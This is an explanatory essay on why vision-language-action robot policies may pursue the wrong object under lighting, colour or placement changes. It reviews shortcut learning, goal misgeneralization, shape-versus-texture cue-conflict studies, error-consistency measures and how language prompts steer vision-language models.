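# Whether embodied agents pursue the wrong object when vision shifts in ways people ignore

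## How an image becomes a choice of object

An embodied agent is a system that perceives and acts in a physical or simulated space, such as a robot arm over a table or a software agent in a maze. Most such agents see through cameras, and a neural network called a vision encoder turns each picture into numbers that the rest of the system uses. People mostly recognise a mug by its overall shape and hardly notice a change in its lighting or colour. Vision encoders can rely more on colour, surface texture, fine detail or background, so a change that a person would ignore can alter those numbers a good deal. Researchers worry that a robot arm will then move smoothly and grip cleanly but pick up the wrong object.

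When an agent pursues the wrong object, it is hard to tell whether vision caused the error, because several steps lie between the camera and the gripper and the mistake can enter at more than one of them.

### The parts of a robot policy

A policy is the learned rule that maps an agent's observations, and any instruction, to its actions. Much current research on robot arms uses vision-language-action models, or VLAs. Developers start with a model pretrained on images and text, then train it to output movements.

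By default, the policy in *CogACT2* (2026) takes four images at each step: the main camera's current view, its view from one second earlier, and one view from each of two wrist cameras. The vision encoder turns these into a row of vectors, called tokens, which the language part of the model processes alongside tokens for the instruction. The image tokens usually far outnumber those for the words. In *Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion*, Kurihara and Sunamoto (2026) studied the VLA GR00T N1.7 on a task with two bowls. Its input held 128 image tokens, 22 tokens for the instruction's shared wording and formatting, and one to four for the word identifying which bowl to take.

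The action head comes last and converts all this into motion. Many developers train and test VLAs on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks for one robot arm. The policy in *World-to-Wrist* (2026) outputs seven numbers per action on LIBERO, three to move the gripper, three to rotate it, and one to open or close it. Policies usually predict a batch of actions at once. The policy in *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) predicted 16 actions on LIBERO and executed eight before it took in new images.

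In the standard design, no step in this chain explicitly records that the mug is the target. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* that the policies they studied contain no explicit representation of what the robot is about to do. Researchers can only infer the choice of object from where the gripper goes.

### What training rewards

Most VLAs learn by imitation. The policy is trained to reproduce the movements in demonstrations, which are recordings of camera images and movements, each paired with an instruction. Yu and colleagues use a common method called flow matching, which mixes a sequence of demonstrated actions A with random noise N as (1 − t)N + tA, where t is between 0 and 1. From the mixture, the images and the instruction, the action head learns to predict A − N, the direction from the noise to the demonstration. Training minimizes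 the squared error of that prediction. When the robot runs, the action head starts from fresh noise and turns it into a usable movement in four steps, each in the direction it predicts.

This penalty compares the agent's movements with the demonstrator's, and no term in it refers to an object. If the demonstrator always reached for a red mug on the left of the table, then "red", "mug-shaped" and "on the left" all predict the movement equally well, and the penalty is the same whichever one the agent relies on. A feature that predicts the right answer in training but not in general is called a shortcut.

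Even the instruction can become redundant in this way. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) gives a short argument for why. Write v for the image, ℓ for the instruction and a for the action. Suppose each scene in the training data nearly always comes with the same task. The uncertainty about the instruction after seeing the image, H(ℓ | v), is then at most a small number ε. The information that the instruction adds about the action, I(a; ℓ | v), cannot exceed H(ℓ | v), so it is also at most ε. A policy with no access to the words can therefore reach a training loss within ε of one that uses them. The policy without words is also simpler, so training may well settle on it, though only experiments can show whether a particular network does.

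Other agents learn from reward, by trial and error. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play simple video games from the screen image alone. In one game, reaching a coin earns 10 points and nothing else earns any. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "run to the right" earned the same reward. After such training, an agent can stay capable in a new setting but pursue a goal other than the intended one, which Langosco and colleagues call goal misgeneralization.

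Demonstrations and rewards show that the agent ended up in the right place, but not which feature of the scene it used to get there. Finding out requires testing the agent in a scene where those features no longer appear together. Such a scene is out of distribution, meaning it is unlike the data the system was trained on.

### Changes that should matter and changes that should not

*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) divides such changes into nuisance changes, which leave the correct action the same, and counterfactual changes, which make a different action correct.

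A robot is told to "put the mug on the tray". Switching on a warmer lamp is a nuisance change, because every colour in the image shifts but the same reach still succeeds. Swapping the mug with a bowl across the table is a counterfactual change, because the old reach would now close on the bowl even though the instruction and the set of objects are the same. Giving a new instruction in the same scene ("put the bowl on the tray") is also a counterfactual change.

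Whether a physical change matters can depend on the instruction. New paint on a mug is irrelevant if the instruction mentions only a mug, but it matters if the instruction mentions a red one. In one real-robot experiment in *ReShoot* (2026), the instruction names the colour of the cube to pick up, and another cube is present as a distractor (an object that the task does not involve). In another, the colours vary but have no bearing on the task. A good policy has to use colour in the first case and ignore it in the second, so simply making an encoder blind to colour would not work.

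### Telling a wrong choice from a bad grip

A robot can fail its task in several ways. In wrong-object pursuit, it competently goes for an object other than the intended one. In an execution failure, it goes for the right object but fumbles the movement. The arm may also move with no recognisable aim. A success rate alone does not distinguish between these failures.

Researchers therefore record an intermediate event. Kurihara and Sunamoto count an approach when the gripper comes within 10 cm of a bowl. *ManipScope* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) records the first object that the robot displaces by at least 5 cm, because touch alone is weak evidence of a choice. In 15 of 21 successful episodes where the robot touched another object first, that object moved less than 5 cm.

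By these measures, the share of failures that involve a wrong object varies enormously between test suites. Pursuing the wrong object was the usual way to fail when Li and colleagues ran twelve trained policies in eleven simulated scenes that require the robot to pick one object from several. The robot displaced a distractor in 84.6% of the 9,587 failures, only the target in 3.0% and nothing in 12.4%. When they reran 2,400 episodes and logged the gripper, the robot grasped a wrong object in 83% of the failures.

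Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Intention to Execution*, found nearly the reverse. Their fine-tuned version of π0, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, brought the gripper close to the right object in 84.5% of episodes, grasped it in 54.4% and finished the task in 30.4%. The first measure is generous, since it counts any episode in which the gripper passes near the right object, however briefly. But the scenes probably matter more, because many contain only the object to move and the one to put it on. With no plausible wrong object to reach for, almost any failure will be one of execution. In the category that combined distractors with indirect wording (a request for a rabbit's favourite vegetable, with a toy bunny beside the carrot), the gripper came close to the right object in only 38.9% of episodes.

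Aimless movement seems to be the rarest of these failures, at least in π0.5, the widely used successor to π0. Chen and colleagues had an annotator label 381 of its runs under altered scenes and instructions. Most runs followed a task familiar from training, and only 4% collapsed without a coherent trajectory. The mix of failures differs for other policies and other changes. When Kurihara and Sunamoto replaced the word for a cabinet with unfamiliar synonyms, GR00T N1.7 failed 81 times. It approached the correct bowl in 54 of those failures and neither bowl in the other 27, so it never went to the wrong one.

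### Three causes of a wrong choice

Suppose the robot has clearly picked up the bowl instead of the mug. One explanation is that, under the new conditions, the encoder's numbers for the mug no longer resembled those of a mug, or its numbers for the bowl came to resemble a mug's. A policy that correctly seeks mugs would then pick up the bowl by mistake.

Another explanation is that the agent perceives the objects correctly but has learned to seek the wrong feature. If every mug in the demonstrations was red, training may have taught it to seek redness. The encoder could then identify the blue mug as a mug, and the arm would still go to the red bowl. In a clear example from Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to reach a yellow line and later usually chose a yellow gem over a red line.

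The last possibility is that the agent hardly uses the object's appearance and instead repeats a memorised place or task. It might reach where the mug used to stand, or carry out whatever job went with the familiar scene. A place is also a feature, and Langosco and colleagues count both the coin agent's run to the right and the preference for yellow as goal misgeneralization. The distinction still matters for testing, because repainting objects exposes a preference for colour but one has to move things to expose a preference for a place.

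The three causes would produce different behaviour in three simple tests. In the table, the original scene has a red mug in its usual place and a bowl elsewhere.

| Test | The encoder misreads an object | Training taught the agent to seek red | The agent repeats a place or task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint the mug blue | The arm goes astray only if the paint makes the encoder confuse the mug with something else | The arm goes to another red object, if there is one | The arm reaches for the usual spot and gets the mug |
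| Swap the mug and the bowl | The arm follows the mug | The arm follows the red object, which is the mug if the bowl is not red | The arm reaches for the usual spot and gets the bowl |
| Remove the instruction | No steady target remains | The arm still seeks red, unless training tied red to the word "mug" | The arm carries out the usual task |

These predictions assume pure cases, and a real policy may combine all three. For instance, an encoder might recognise objects partly by their background, in which case a swap could also cause a misreading.

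The test without an instruction needs particular care because imitation training never teaches a robot to stay still when it has nothing to do. Jang and colleagues note that each demonstration starts with an instruction and ends when the task is complete, and that some developers also delete the moments when the robot stands still. When the researchers gave six policies an empty instruction, the arm started moving in every episode. The cause therefore has to be inferred from where the arm goes, not from the fact that it moves.

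Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, ran this test across LIBERO. Without any instruction, the average success of π0.5 fell from 96.9% to 51.7%, that of OpenVLA-OFT, another VLA, from 97.1% to 69.1%, and that of π0 from 94.2% to 18.5%. Results differed sharply between groups of tasks. On the group that varies the object, OpenVLA-OFT scored 98.2% without instructions and 98.4% with them, which fits a policy that has memorised the task and is very hard to reconcile with one that looks for whatever the instruction names. On the group where ten tasks share one scene, it scored 10.0% without instructions. A robot would get that score by doing the same one of the ten tasks every time, and *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports such a default for OpenVLA-OFT, which turns on the stove or puts the bowl on it when instructions are degraded.

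Not every policy behaves like this. When Kurihara and Sunamoto deleted the phrase that told GR00T N1.7 which bowl to take, the gripper approached neither bowl in 91 of 100 episodes, so the choice in those two tasks did depend on the words. But a memorized movement can depend on words too. If the instruction triggers a familiar movement, deleting the instruction will prevent the movement, and the result will look like good language understanding until somebody swaps the objects.

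For this reason, the cause of a wrong pick cannot be determined from that pick alone. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this applies to their 84.6% figure, since a robot that commits to the wrong object may have misperceived the candidates or disregarded the instruction, and the displaced object looks the same in both cases.

### An illustration with numbers

The following imaginary policy shows why some visual changes misdirect an agent and others don't, though real VLAs do not compute such tidy scores.

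Suppose the instruction is to get the mug. The policy gives each object a score from 0 to 1 for how well it matches the mug seen in training, with a weight of 0.2 on shape, 0.6 on colour and 0.2 on place. The arm goes to the object with the highest score.

| Scene | Mug | Bowl | The arm goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red mug in its usual place, red bowl elsewhere | 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 1.0 | 0.6 | the mug |
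| The same, with the mug painted blue | 0.2 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.4 | 0.6 | the bowl |
| The original scene, with dim light that halves every colour match | 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.7 | 0.3 | the mug |
| Blue mug in its usual place, green bowl elsewhere | 0.4 | 0 | the mug |

The mug's score starts 0.4 above the bowl's. Blue paint lowers the mug's score by 0.6 and leaves the bowl's unchanged, so the bowl now leads by 0.2. Dim light lowers both scores by 0.3, so the mug still leads by 0.4. Both shifts change the encoder's numbers, but a shift misdirects the agent only if it changes the ranking of the objects.

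The last row matters for test design. This policy depends on colour more than on everything else combined, yet it still picks up a blue mug if nothing red is nearby. An experimenter who repainted the mug but included no competing red object would record a success and might conclude that the policy recognises mugs by shape.

The weights determine which changes make the policy choose the wrong object. With weights of 0.8 on place and 0.1 each on shape and colour, painting the mug blue lowers its score only to 0.9, while the red bowl scores 0.1. Swapping the two original red objects instead lowers the mug's score to 0.2 and raises the bowl's to 0.9. If the encoder misread an object, the error would arise before the sum, as a wrong value for the shape match, and the weight on shape would limit its effect. With both red objects back in their original places, an encoder that mistook each shape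 for the other would still leave this policy's mug ahead by 0.9 to 0.2. With weights of 0.8 on shape and 0.1 each on colour and place, the same error would put the bowl ahead by 0.9 to 0.2.

Chen and colleagues tested π0.5 on LIBERO's object tasks. It succeeded in 98.6% of runs in the ordinary scenes, in 94.4% when the objects had a new appearance, and in 18.2% when the target had swapped places with another object. The drop after the swap suggests that much of the model's success had little to do with recognising the object, so the 94.4% may not be evidence of robust vision.

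## Which visual cues people and encoders use

The claim that encoders and people use different cues comes from experiments in which both name the object in a picture. They involve no robots, so they provide evidence only about whether an encoder misidentifies an object, not about what a policy has learned to seek. The best-known experiment dates from 2018, and researchers still disagree about what it measured.

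### The cue-conflict experiment

In 2018 the standard vision encoder was a convolutional neural network (CNN), which slides small filters over a picture and combines their outputs layer by layer. Many researchers assumed that early layers detect edges and later layers assemble them into parts and whole shapes. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested that assumption in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, sorted into 1,000 categories, on which most encoders of the time were trained.

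One experiment removed visual cues from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as cat, car and bottle, by turning them into greyscale copies, black silhouettes and line drawings. People and networks recognised the greyscale copies equally well. Networks did much worse than people on the silhouettes, and the gap was even wider on the line drawings. The networks may need texture, or networks trained on photographs may cope badly with images that look so unlike photographs.

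To get round this, the researchers made cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another but still look fairly natural. They collected 48 textures, three per category. Animal textures were mostly close-ups of skin or fur, and textures for manufactured things showed many copies of the same object, such as bottles side by side. An algorithm called style transfer then repainted the object photographs. It keeps the photograph's layout, as a neural network encodes it, and matches the texture image's statistics on which visual features occur together, regardless of where they occur. One image showed a cat with an elephant's skin. The researchers made five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in all, and left out of the analysis the 80 whose shape and texture belonged to the same category. They used only source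 pictures that all four networks in the study classified correctly.

Ten people then sorted the images in a dark cabin. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise to cut short further processing. (The paper's main text has 300 milliseconds, but only 200 fits the stated length of a trial.) Participants then had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 icons. The instructions were neutral and told them there was no right or wrong answer.

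When people chose either the shape category or the texture category, they chose the shape 95.9% of the time. For four convolutional networks, the figure was 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16). For the image of the cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50 assigned a probability of 64% to "Indian elephant", and its next two most probable labels were a lemur and a swan.

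Two more groups of ten people saw the same images with different instructions. The group told to go by shape answered almost exactly like the neutral group. The group told to ignore shape and click on the texture still leaned substantially towards shape, which Geirhos and colleagues took to mean that people find shape extremely hard to ignore.

### What the shape-bias score leaves out

The percentages above are shape-bias scores, which researchers now use widely to compare encoders:

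shape bias = shape choices / (shape choices + texture choices)

The shape-bias formula leaves out images that the observer classified by neither shape nor texture. Suppose a network classifies 1,000 cue-conflict images, 150 by shape, 450 by texture and 400 as something else. Its shape bias is 150 / (150 + 450), or 25%, although it classified only 15% of the images by shape. A much worse network that classified 15 of the images by shape and 45 by texture would also score 25%. The score can even rise when a network gets worse. If the first network made only 150 texture choices and the same 150 shape choices, its score would double to 50%.

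*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that the shape-bias formula leaves out most of the answers convolutional networks give when they can use any of the 1,000 ImageNet labels. On average, their answers matched the shape on 4% of cue-conflict images, the texture on 21%, and neither on the remaining three quarters. When the researchers restricted the answers to the benchmark's own categories, the averages rose to 20% for shape and 30% for texture. The formula gives a shape bias of 16% for the first pair of averages and 40% for the second, although the networks and images were the same.

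Kim and colleagues regard the restricted list as a distortion, because a network whose best guess is "rabbit" can get credit for "cat" if "rabbit" is not on the list. That seems right for a classifier, but a robot arm does choose from a short list, since it can only reach for what is on the table. If the encoder's best guess for a mug is an object that isn't on the table, the choice between the mug and the bowl may well depend on the encoder's weaker guesses.

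Many of the images also show one of their cues badly. A keyboard repainted with elephant skin, for example, no longer looks like a keyboard. Kim and colleagues had 88 people identify the shape in some images and the texture in others, and measured how well they agreed on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures. This weakens the 2018 result for humans. People told to click on the texture may have clicked on the shape because they could not identify the texture, and this may also explain some of the 95.9%.

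### Taking away one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) raise broader objections in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that style transfer carries over colours and pieces of outline along with the texture. It also spreads the texture across the background, so a network that pools evidence from the whole picture receives far more texture than shape. The icons that people clicked in 2018 were small silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape.

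In a control experiment in their 2018 paper, Geirhos and colleagues filled silhouettes with texture and left the background white. People still went by shape, and the networks' texture bias was less pronounced. This fits the objection, though Geirhos and colleagues caution that these images are much harder to interpret because their shape and texture are less clearly distinct.

Burgert and colleagues also argue that the cue a network follows when shape and texture conflict may not be the one it relies on in ordinary photographs. It might follow texture in the conflicting images because the texture there is so conspicuous. They therefore weakened one cue at a time and measured how much each observer's accuracy fell.

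The experiment used 800 photographs, 50 for each of 16 categories, mostly ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. Cutting each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the tiles disrupted overall shape. A 6 × 6 grid also broke up local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel. A filter that smooths fine surface variation but largely preserves edges disrupted texture, and converting the picture to greyscale removed colour. Twenty people each saw only one version of any photograph, for 200 milliseconds. They chose from written category names instead of icons and could click "not clear".

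The table shows the percentage of original accuracy that each observer kept. The two ResNet-50 rows are for networks with the same design but different training. ConvNeXtV2 is a newer convolutional design, and MobileNetV3 is a small one. ViT is a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and relates every patch to every other. The CLIP model here also uses a vision transformer and was trained to match images to their captions.

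| Observer | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5 | 21.7 | 76.1 | 85.9 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
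| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

With basic training, ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy without fine texture but only 28% when the small tiles were shuffled. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have no built-in texture bias and depend mainly on local shape. Better training more than doubled the 28% with the same design. MobileNetV3 also had a modern training recipe but kept only 22%, so such training doesn't guarantee robustness to shuffling. CLIP came within three percentage points of people in every column.

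Colour mattered least to nearly every network, perhaps because ImageNet labels seldom depend on it. This is reassuring for encoders, but a policy can still learn to pursue objects of a particular colour.

Shuffling also draws a grid of seams across the picture, which could itself lower a network's accuracy. To check, the researchers laid the seams over intact photographs. On an 8 × 8 grid, the basic ResNet-50 scored 54% with the seams alone and 7% with the tiles shuffled, so the seams explain a good part of the drop but not all of it. For ConvNeXtV2, the two figures were 91% and 35%. The researchers did not show these overlays to people, but people would probably recognize a photograph with thin lines across it without trouble.

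### What the texture account can still claim

The comparison between 80% and 28% is uneven. Burgert and colleagues found that the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. A network that relied equally on both cues would therefore probably perform worse after the shuffle. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their methods reduce a cue without eliminating it.

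A study with harsher smoothing got nearly the opposite result for an ordinary convolutional network. In *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025) removed texture by spreading colours along edges but hardly across them, in 16,384 small steps, until surfaces were almost flat. To remove shape, they divided each picture into 32 irregular cells and filled each cell with a random piece of the same picture. ResNet-101, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, classified 33% of the flattened pictures correctly and 85% of the scrambled ones. These figures suggest that losing texture reduces its accuracy far more than losing shape.

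Piece size can't explain the disagreement, because 32 cells and 36 tiles divide a picture about equally finely. The way the picture is cut seems to matter a great deal. Average accuracy across the classifiers that Heinert and colleagues tested was 85% with the irregular cells, 69% with an 8 × 8 grid of squares, and 34% with diamonds about the same size as those squares. Estimates of how much a network relies on shape therefore depend heavily on how the experimenter destroyed the shape.

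The 2018 test's ranking of networks is more robust. Heinert and colleagues combined their two accuracies into their own shape-bias score and compared it with the cue-conflict score across 43 classifiers. The rank correlation was about 0.9, so the 2018 ranking is not an artifact of style transfer. This does not settle whether networks in general favour texture, because Heinert and colleagues divide each accuracy by the average over all the networks they tested, which puts a typical network near the middle of their scale whatever it relies on.

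The disagreement is also partly about definitions. Geirhos and colleagues count a pattern as texture if its statistics are the same throughout, even if it contains small shapes, so an image filled with bottles can serve as a bottle texture. Burgert and colleagues class the contours of an object's parts as local shape. The neck of a bottle, repeated across a picture, could therefore count as either. Both groups describe older convolutional networks as depending heavily on small-scale structure. Geirhos and colleagues also report that networks limited to windows of 9 × 9 pixels, with no information about how the windows fit together, had the right ImageNet label among their top five guesses 70% of the time, against 93% for ResNet-50. Tiny patches evidently carry a lot of information about what a photograph shows, and ordinary training does little to make a network use larger structure.

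In Burgert and colleagues' study, people lost less accuracy than any of the twelve networks in every condition, including the one that disrupted overall shape. This result complicates the usual account of human vision. People follow shape when it conflicts with texture, but they do not seem to need it very much, and they use the remaining cues when one is removed.

### Fine detail, background and changes too small to see

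Texture and shape are loose categories, but researchers can measure spatial frequency exactly. It is the number of light-dark cycles that fit across a picture. A broad shadow has a low spatial frequency, and the weave of a cloth has a high one. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) used this measure in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* to find out which levels of detail people and networks depend on.

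Researchers took 1,100 ImageNet photographs in 16 categories, made them grey and faint, and added noise confined to one of seven spatial-frequency bands. For each band, they measured the noise strength at which an observer's accuracy fell to 50%. If weak noise in a band lowers accuracy this much, the observer must depend on detail at that scale. A curve fitted to the seven thresholds describes the range of detail the observer uses.

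For the 14 people, this range was about one octave wide, so its highest frequency was twice its lowest. Sensitivity typically peaked at around 28 to 56 cycles per picture, or patterns that repeat every four to eight pixels in these images. Earlier studies had found the same width for reading letters and detecting stripes. The 76 networks used a range two to four times as wide, which included both finer and coarser detail. Noise at those finer and coarser scales impairs a network, while people recognise the object as well as before. This is perhaps the clearest demonstration of a change that people ignore but encoders do not, although the faint grey pictures differ greatly from a robot's camera images.

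The width, centre and peak of a network's range together accounted for 51% of the variation in shape bias between networks. In Subramanian and colleagues' data, adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand deliberately misleading changes to its input, made some of the networks more robust but widened their range further. This complicates their suggestion that a narrower range might make a network both more shape-biased and more robust.

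Those misleading changes, called adversarial perturbations, are the extreme case of a difference that people disregard. An attacker who can analyse a network can compute a slight change to a picture that makes the network misclassify it, and people often cannot see the change. Subramanian and colleagues cite earlier work that found most of the strength of these perturbations at high spatial frequencies, beyond the range that people use. The perturbations show that an encoder's output can change drastically while the picture looks the same to people. But attackers have to design them, so they are poor evidence of how often new lighting or a scratch on a mug would have such an effect.

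There is less evidence about backgrounds. Networks' texture bias shrank when the texture stayed inside the object's silhouette, which suggests that an object's surroundings influence the label networks give it. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, believe that current models "in all likelihood" use background pixels to recognise badly distorted objects, but they did not test this. Backgrounds may matter more for robots than these studies can show, because the table and the wall behind it may hardly change over thousands of demonstrations.

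### Whether networks fail where people fail

A few years ago, encoders did worse than people on distorted pictures, but Li, Klein and colleagues found that the best models no longer do. This suggests that the best encoders don't simply use worse cues than people. Large training sets gathered from the web already contain plenty of blur and noise, so the team invented six distortions that those sets are unlikely to include. Examples include replacing the picture with a mosaic of other pictures, covering it with stickers, and breaking it into bent vertical lines. They tested 58 vision models and 19 people, who looked at each picture for up to 2.5 seconds and gave 11,400 answers in total.

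Low accuracy on distorted images no longer distinguishes machine vision from human vision. The best model was far more accurate than the best person on stickers, overlaid geometric shapes and a checkerboard of light and dark squares. The two were about equally accurate on the other three distortions, though people beat every model on the most severe version of the vertical lines. Comparing the best of 58 models with the best of 19 people somewhat favors the models, and older networks such as the ResNets remained well behind on the harder distortions.

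Two observers can be equally accurate and still fail on different pictures, which would suggest that they use different cues. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) introduced a measure for this called error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two observers agree on a picture if both classify it correctly or both get it wrong. Suppose each is 80% accurate. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the pictures and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so their expected agreement would be 0.68. If they actually agree on 0.84, then κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Out of 100 pictures, each observer misses 20, and 12 of those misses are shared, compared with about 4 if their errors were unrelated. If they missed the same 20, κ would be 1.

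The measure has two limits. It does not record what the wrong answers were, so two observers count as agreeing even if one takes a mug for a bowl and the other takes it for a bottle. Its maximum is also low when the observers' accuracies differ widely. If a person is 80% accurate and a model 98%, κ cannot exceed 0.15, even if the person missed every picture the model missed.

On the LAION-C pictures, error consistency between people and models ranged from 0 to 0.4. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) had reported the same range for older models and other pictures. Li, Klein and colleagues infer that models have become much more accurate without becoming more human-like.

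Part of this variation may come from mixing easy pictures with ones too distorted for people to recognise. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) reanalysed existing human answers, sorting 65 distortion settings by how much each lowered human accuracy and setting aside those at which people were only guessing. Convolutional networks made more human-like errors than vision transformers on mild distortions, but the order reversed on severe ones. With severe blur or noise, the error consistency of convolutional networks with people was close to zero. Models trained on pictures and text together, such as CLIP, were the most consistently human-like, but no model agreed with people nearly as closely as people agree with one another.

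Xu and colleagues also measured how often two observers who both misidentify a picture give the same wrong answer. This is arguably the more useful measure for a robot, because it concerns what the mug was mistaken for. When the distortion is mild, people often give the same wrong answer, and several models came close to the human level of agreement. So a person would find at least some of the encoders' mistakes understandable.

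The newest models narrow the gap further, at least on one task. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models on Gestalt grouping, the human tendency to see separate parts as wholes. One of the four tasks was to recognise 80 filled silhouettes, for which they reused ten people's answers from the 2018 study. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people, but only four of those matched the error consistency that people have with one another. The other 30 reached a median of 78% of that level. The four that matched it are all proprietary models that take pictures and text, led by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

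The accuracy result deserves some caution because the ten people saw each silhouette for a fraction of a second, while the models had no such limit. The low maximum of κ for very accurate models could explain some of the consistency result, but not all of it, because several of the models that fell short were as accurate as the four that did not.

Xu and colleagues found no models that reached the human level, which does not necessarily contradict Athreya and Malladi's finding that four did. Xu and colleagues tested less capable models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and comparatively small models such as CLIP, and averaged over many distortions. Silhouettes are a single task with few pictures, and human-likeness did not carry over well between tasks, with correlations between model rankings ranging from 0.15 to 0.62. Comparing two encoders that learned from pictures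 and captions may be more informative for robots. CLIP was about as accurate as people on silhouettes and nearly reached the human level of error consistency. SigLIP, a similar encoder that several VLAs use, was more accurate than people but shared little of their pattern of errors.

### What "relies on different cues" now means

Convolutional networks from the 2010s classify cue-conflict images mostly by texture, while people classify them mostly by shape. This description fits newer encoders poorly, and even in the older networks, what looks like reliance on texture may be reliance on small pieces of shape.

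The remaining difference between people and encoders is mostly in how they weigh conflicting cues. When Burgert and colleagues weakened only one cue, CLIP held up almost exactly as well as people did. When Heinert and colleagues tested a slightly different version of CLIP on the original cue-conflict images, its shape bias was 56%. SigLIP scored 48% and ResNet-101 18%, while people had scored 96%. Even if badly rendered textures inflate the human figure, the gap is wide. CLIP can evidently recognise objects by their shape, but it is much more likely than a person to go by texture when the two conflict.

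This suggests that an embodied agent with a modern encoder will probably still recognize a mug when only its surface changes, because the encoder can use the handle and outline. Mistakes are more likely if the new surface resembles some other object, or if another object has the mug's old surface, like the red bowl in the earlier illustration.

An encoder's weighting of these cues can also change with its training data. In the 2018 study, training on stylized pictures raised the shape bias of ResNet-50 from 22% to 81%. When Burgert and colleagues trained the same network design on satellite images, it came to depend more on texture. On most of their medical images, it depended more on colour. Further training on robot demonstrations, in which the same few objects appear repeatedly, could change the balance between cues again.

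## What language adds and robot training removes

A robot that follows instructions has to connect words with what it sees. A VLA contains a pretrained vision-language model (VLM), which takes in pictures and text and answers in text. The VLM's language part can change which visual cues determine the answer, and later training on robot demonstrations can change that again.

### How a language model uses an encoder

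On its own, CLIP converts a picture and each candidate label into one vector apiece, then picks the label whose vector is most similar to the picture's. In a VLM, the encoder instead supplies many vectors for the picture, and a small network called a projector converts them into the form that the language model uses for words. The language model processes them together with the question. If the vectors for a cat with elephant skin contain evidence of both animals, the language model can determine which one is named.

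*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) tested VLMs on the 2018 cue-conflict images by asking them to choose from 16 lettered categories. The models' shape bias ranged from 53% to 74% and averaged 62%, or 64% when the models wrote short captions instead. A CLIP encoder that many of these VLMs use scored about 60% on its own. All these scores are well below the human score.

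Adding a language model to a vision encoder evidently alters its decisions, but doesn't reliably shift them towards shape. When the researchers compared VLMs with their own encoders, shape bias rose in five of the eleven pairs and fell in six. The changes ranged from −9.5 to +7.4 percentage points and averaged almost zero. Only four were statistically significant, two in each direction. This comparison supports a weaker claim than the researchers' conclusion that VLMs lean towards shape more than plain encoders do.

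It also tends to discard the cue that didn't decide the answer. In the three VLMs whose probabilities the researchers could inspect, one answer received nearly all the confidence. One of them, LLaVA-NeXT 7B, had both the shape and the texture category among its two most likely answers for only 17.7% of images. So when a model answers "elephant", "cat" is usually not its second guess, even though the cat's outline is in the picture.

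### How far a prompt can shift the choice

If the language model influences whether a VLM relies on shape or texture, changing the prompt might change which one it uses. Gavrikov and colleagues tried prompts that asked for the shape or the texture, and also had another language model write prompts and revise them based on their scores. Across prompts, the shape bias of one VLM, InternVL-Chat 1.1, ranged from 49% to 72% with little change in accuracy. Prompts for texture had more effect than prompts for shape, which often did no better than a neutral question. The automatic search used the test images themselves, so it shows that such prompts exist, but not that anyone could find them in advance for a new scene.

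*Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, helps explain the limit. It tests seven other conflicts, such as two objects side by side, one object partly in front of another, or a written word over a picture of something else. Prompts worked almost perfectly for some of them. When told to go by the written word, four VLMs did so at least 98% of the time, although by default they had mostly named the object.

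Prompts did much less for fine and coarse detail. In these images the coarse detail came from one object and the fine detail from another. People named the coarse one 79.5% of the time and the four VLMs between 42% and 60%. The noise experiments of Subramanian and colleagues would suggest a difference in this direction. Asking for the coarse object raised the VLMs only to between 57% and 68%. Simple classifiers trained on the encoder's output could barely recover several of the cues that resisted prompting, so the information may never have reached the language model in a usable form. Learned vectors inserted into the encoder, whose own weights stayed fixed, steered the choice between fine and coarse detail, and between foreground and background, to 87–99%, whereas prompts on the same models had reached at most 68%.

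By the same logic, telling a robot to "pick up the mug, whatever its colour" can help only if the encoder passes on enough information about the mug's shape.

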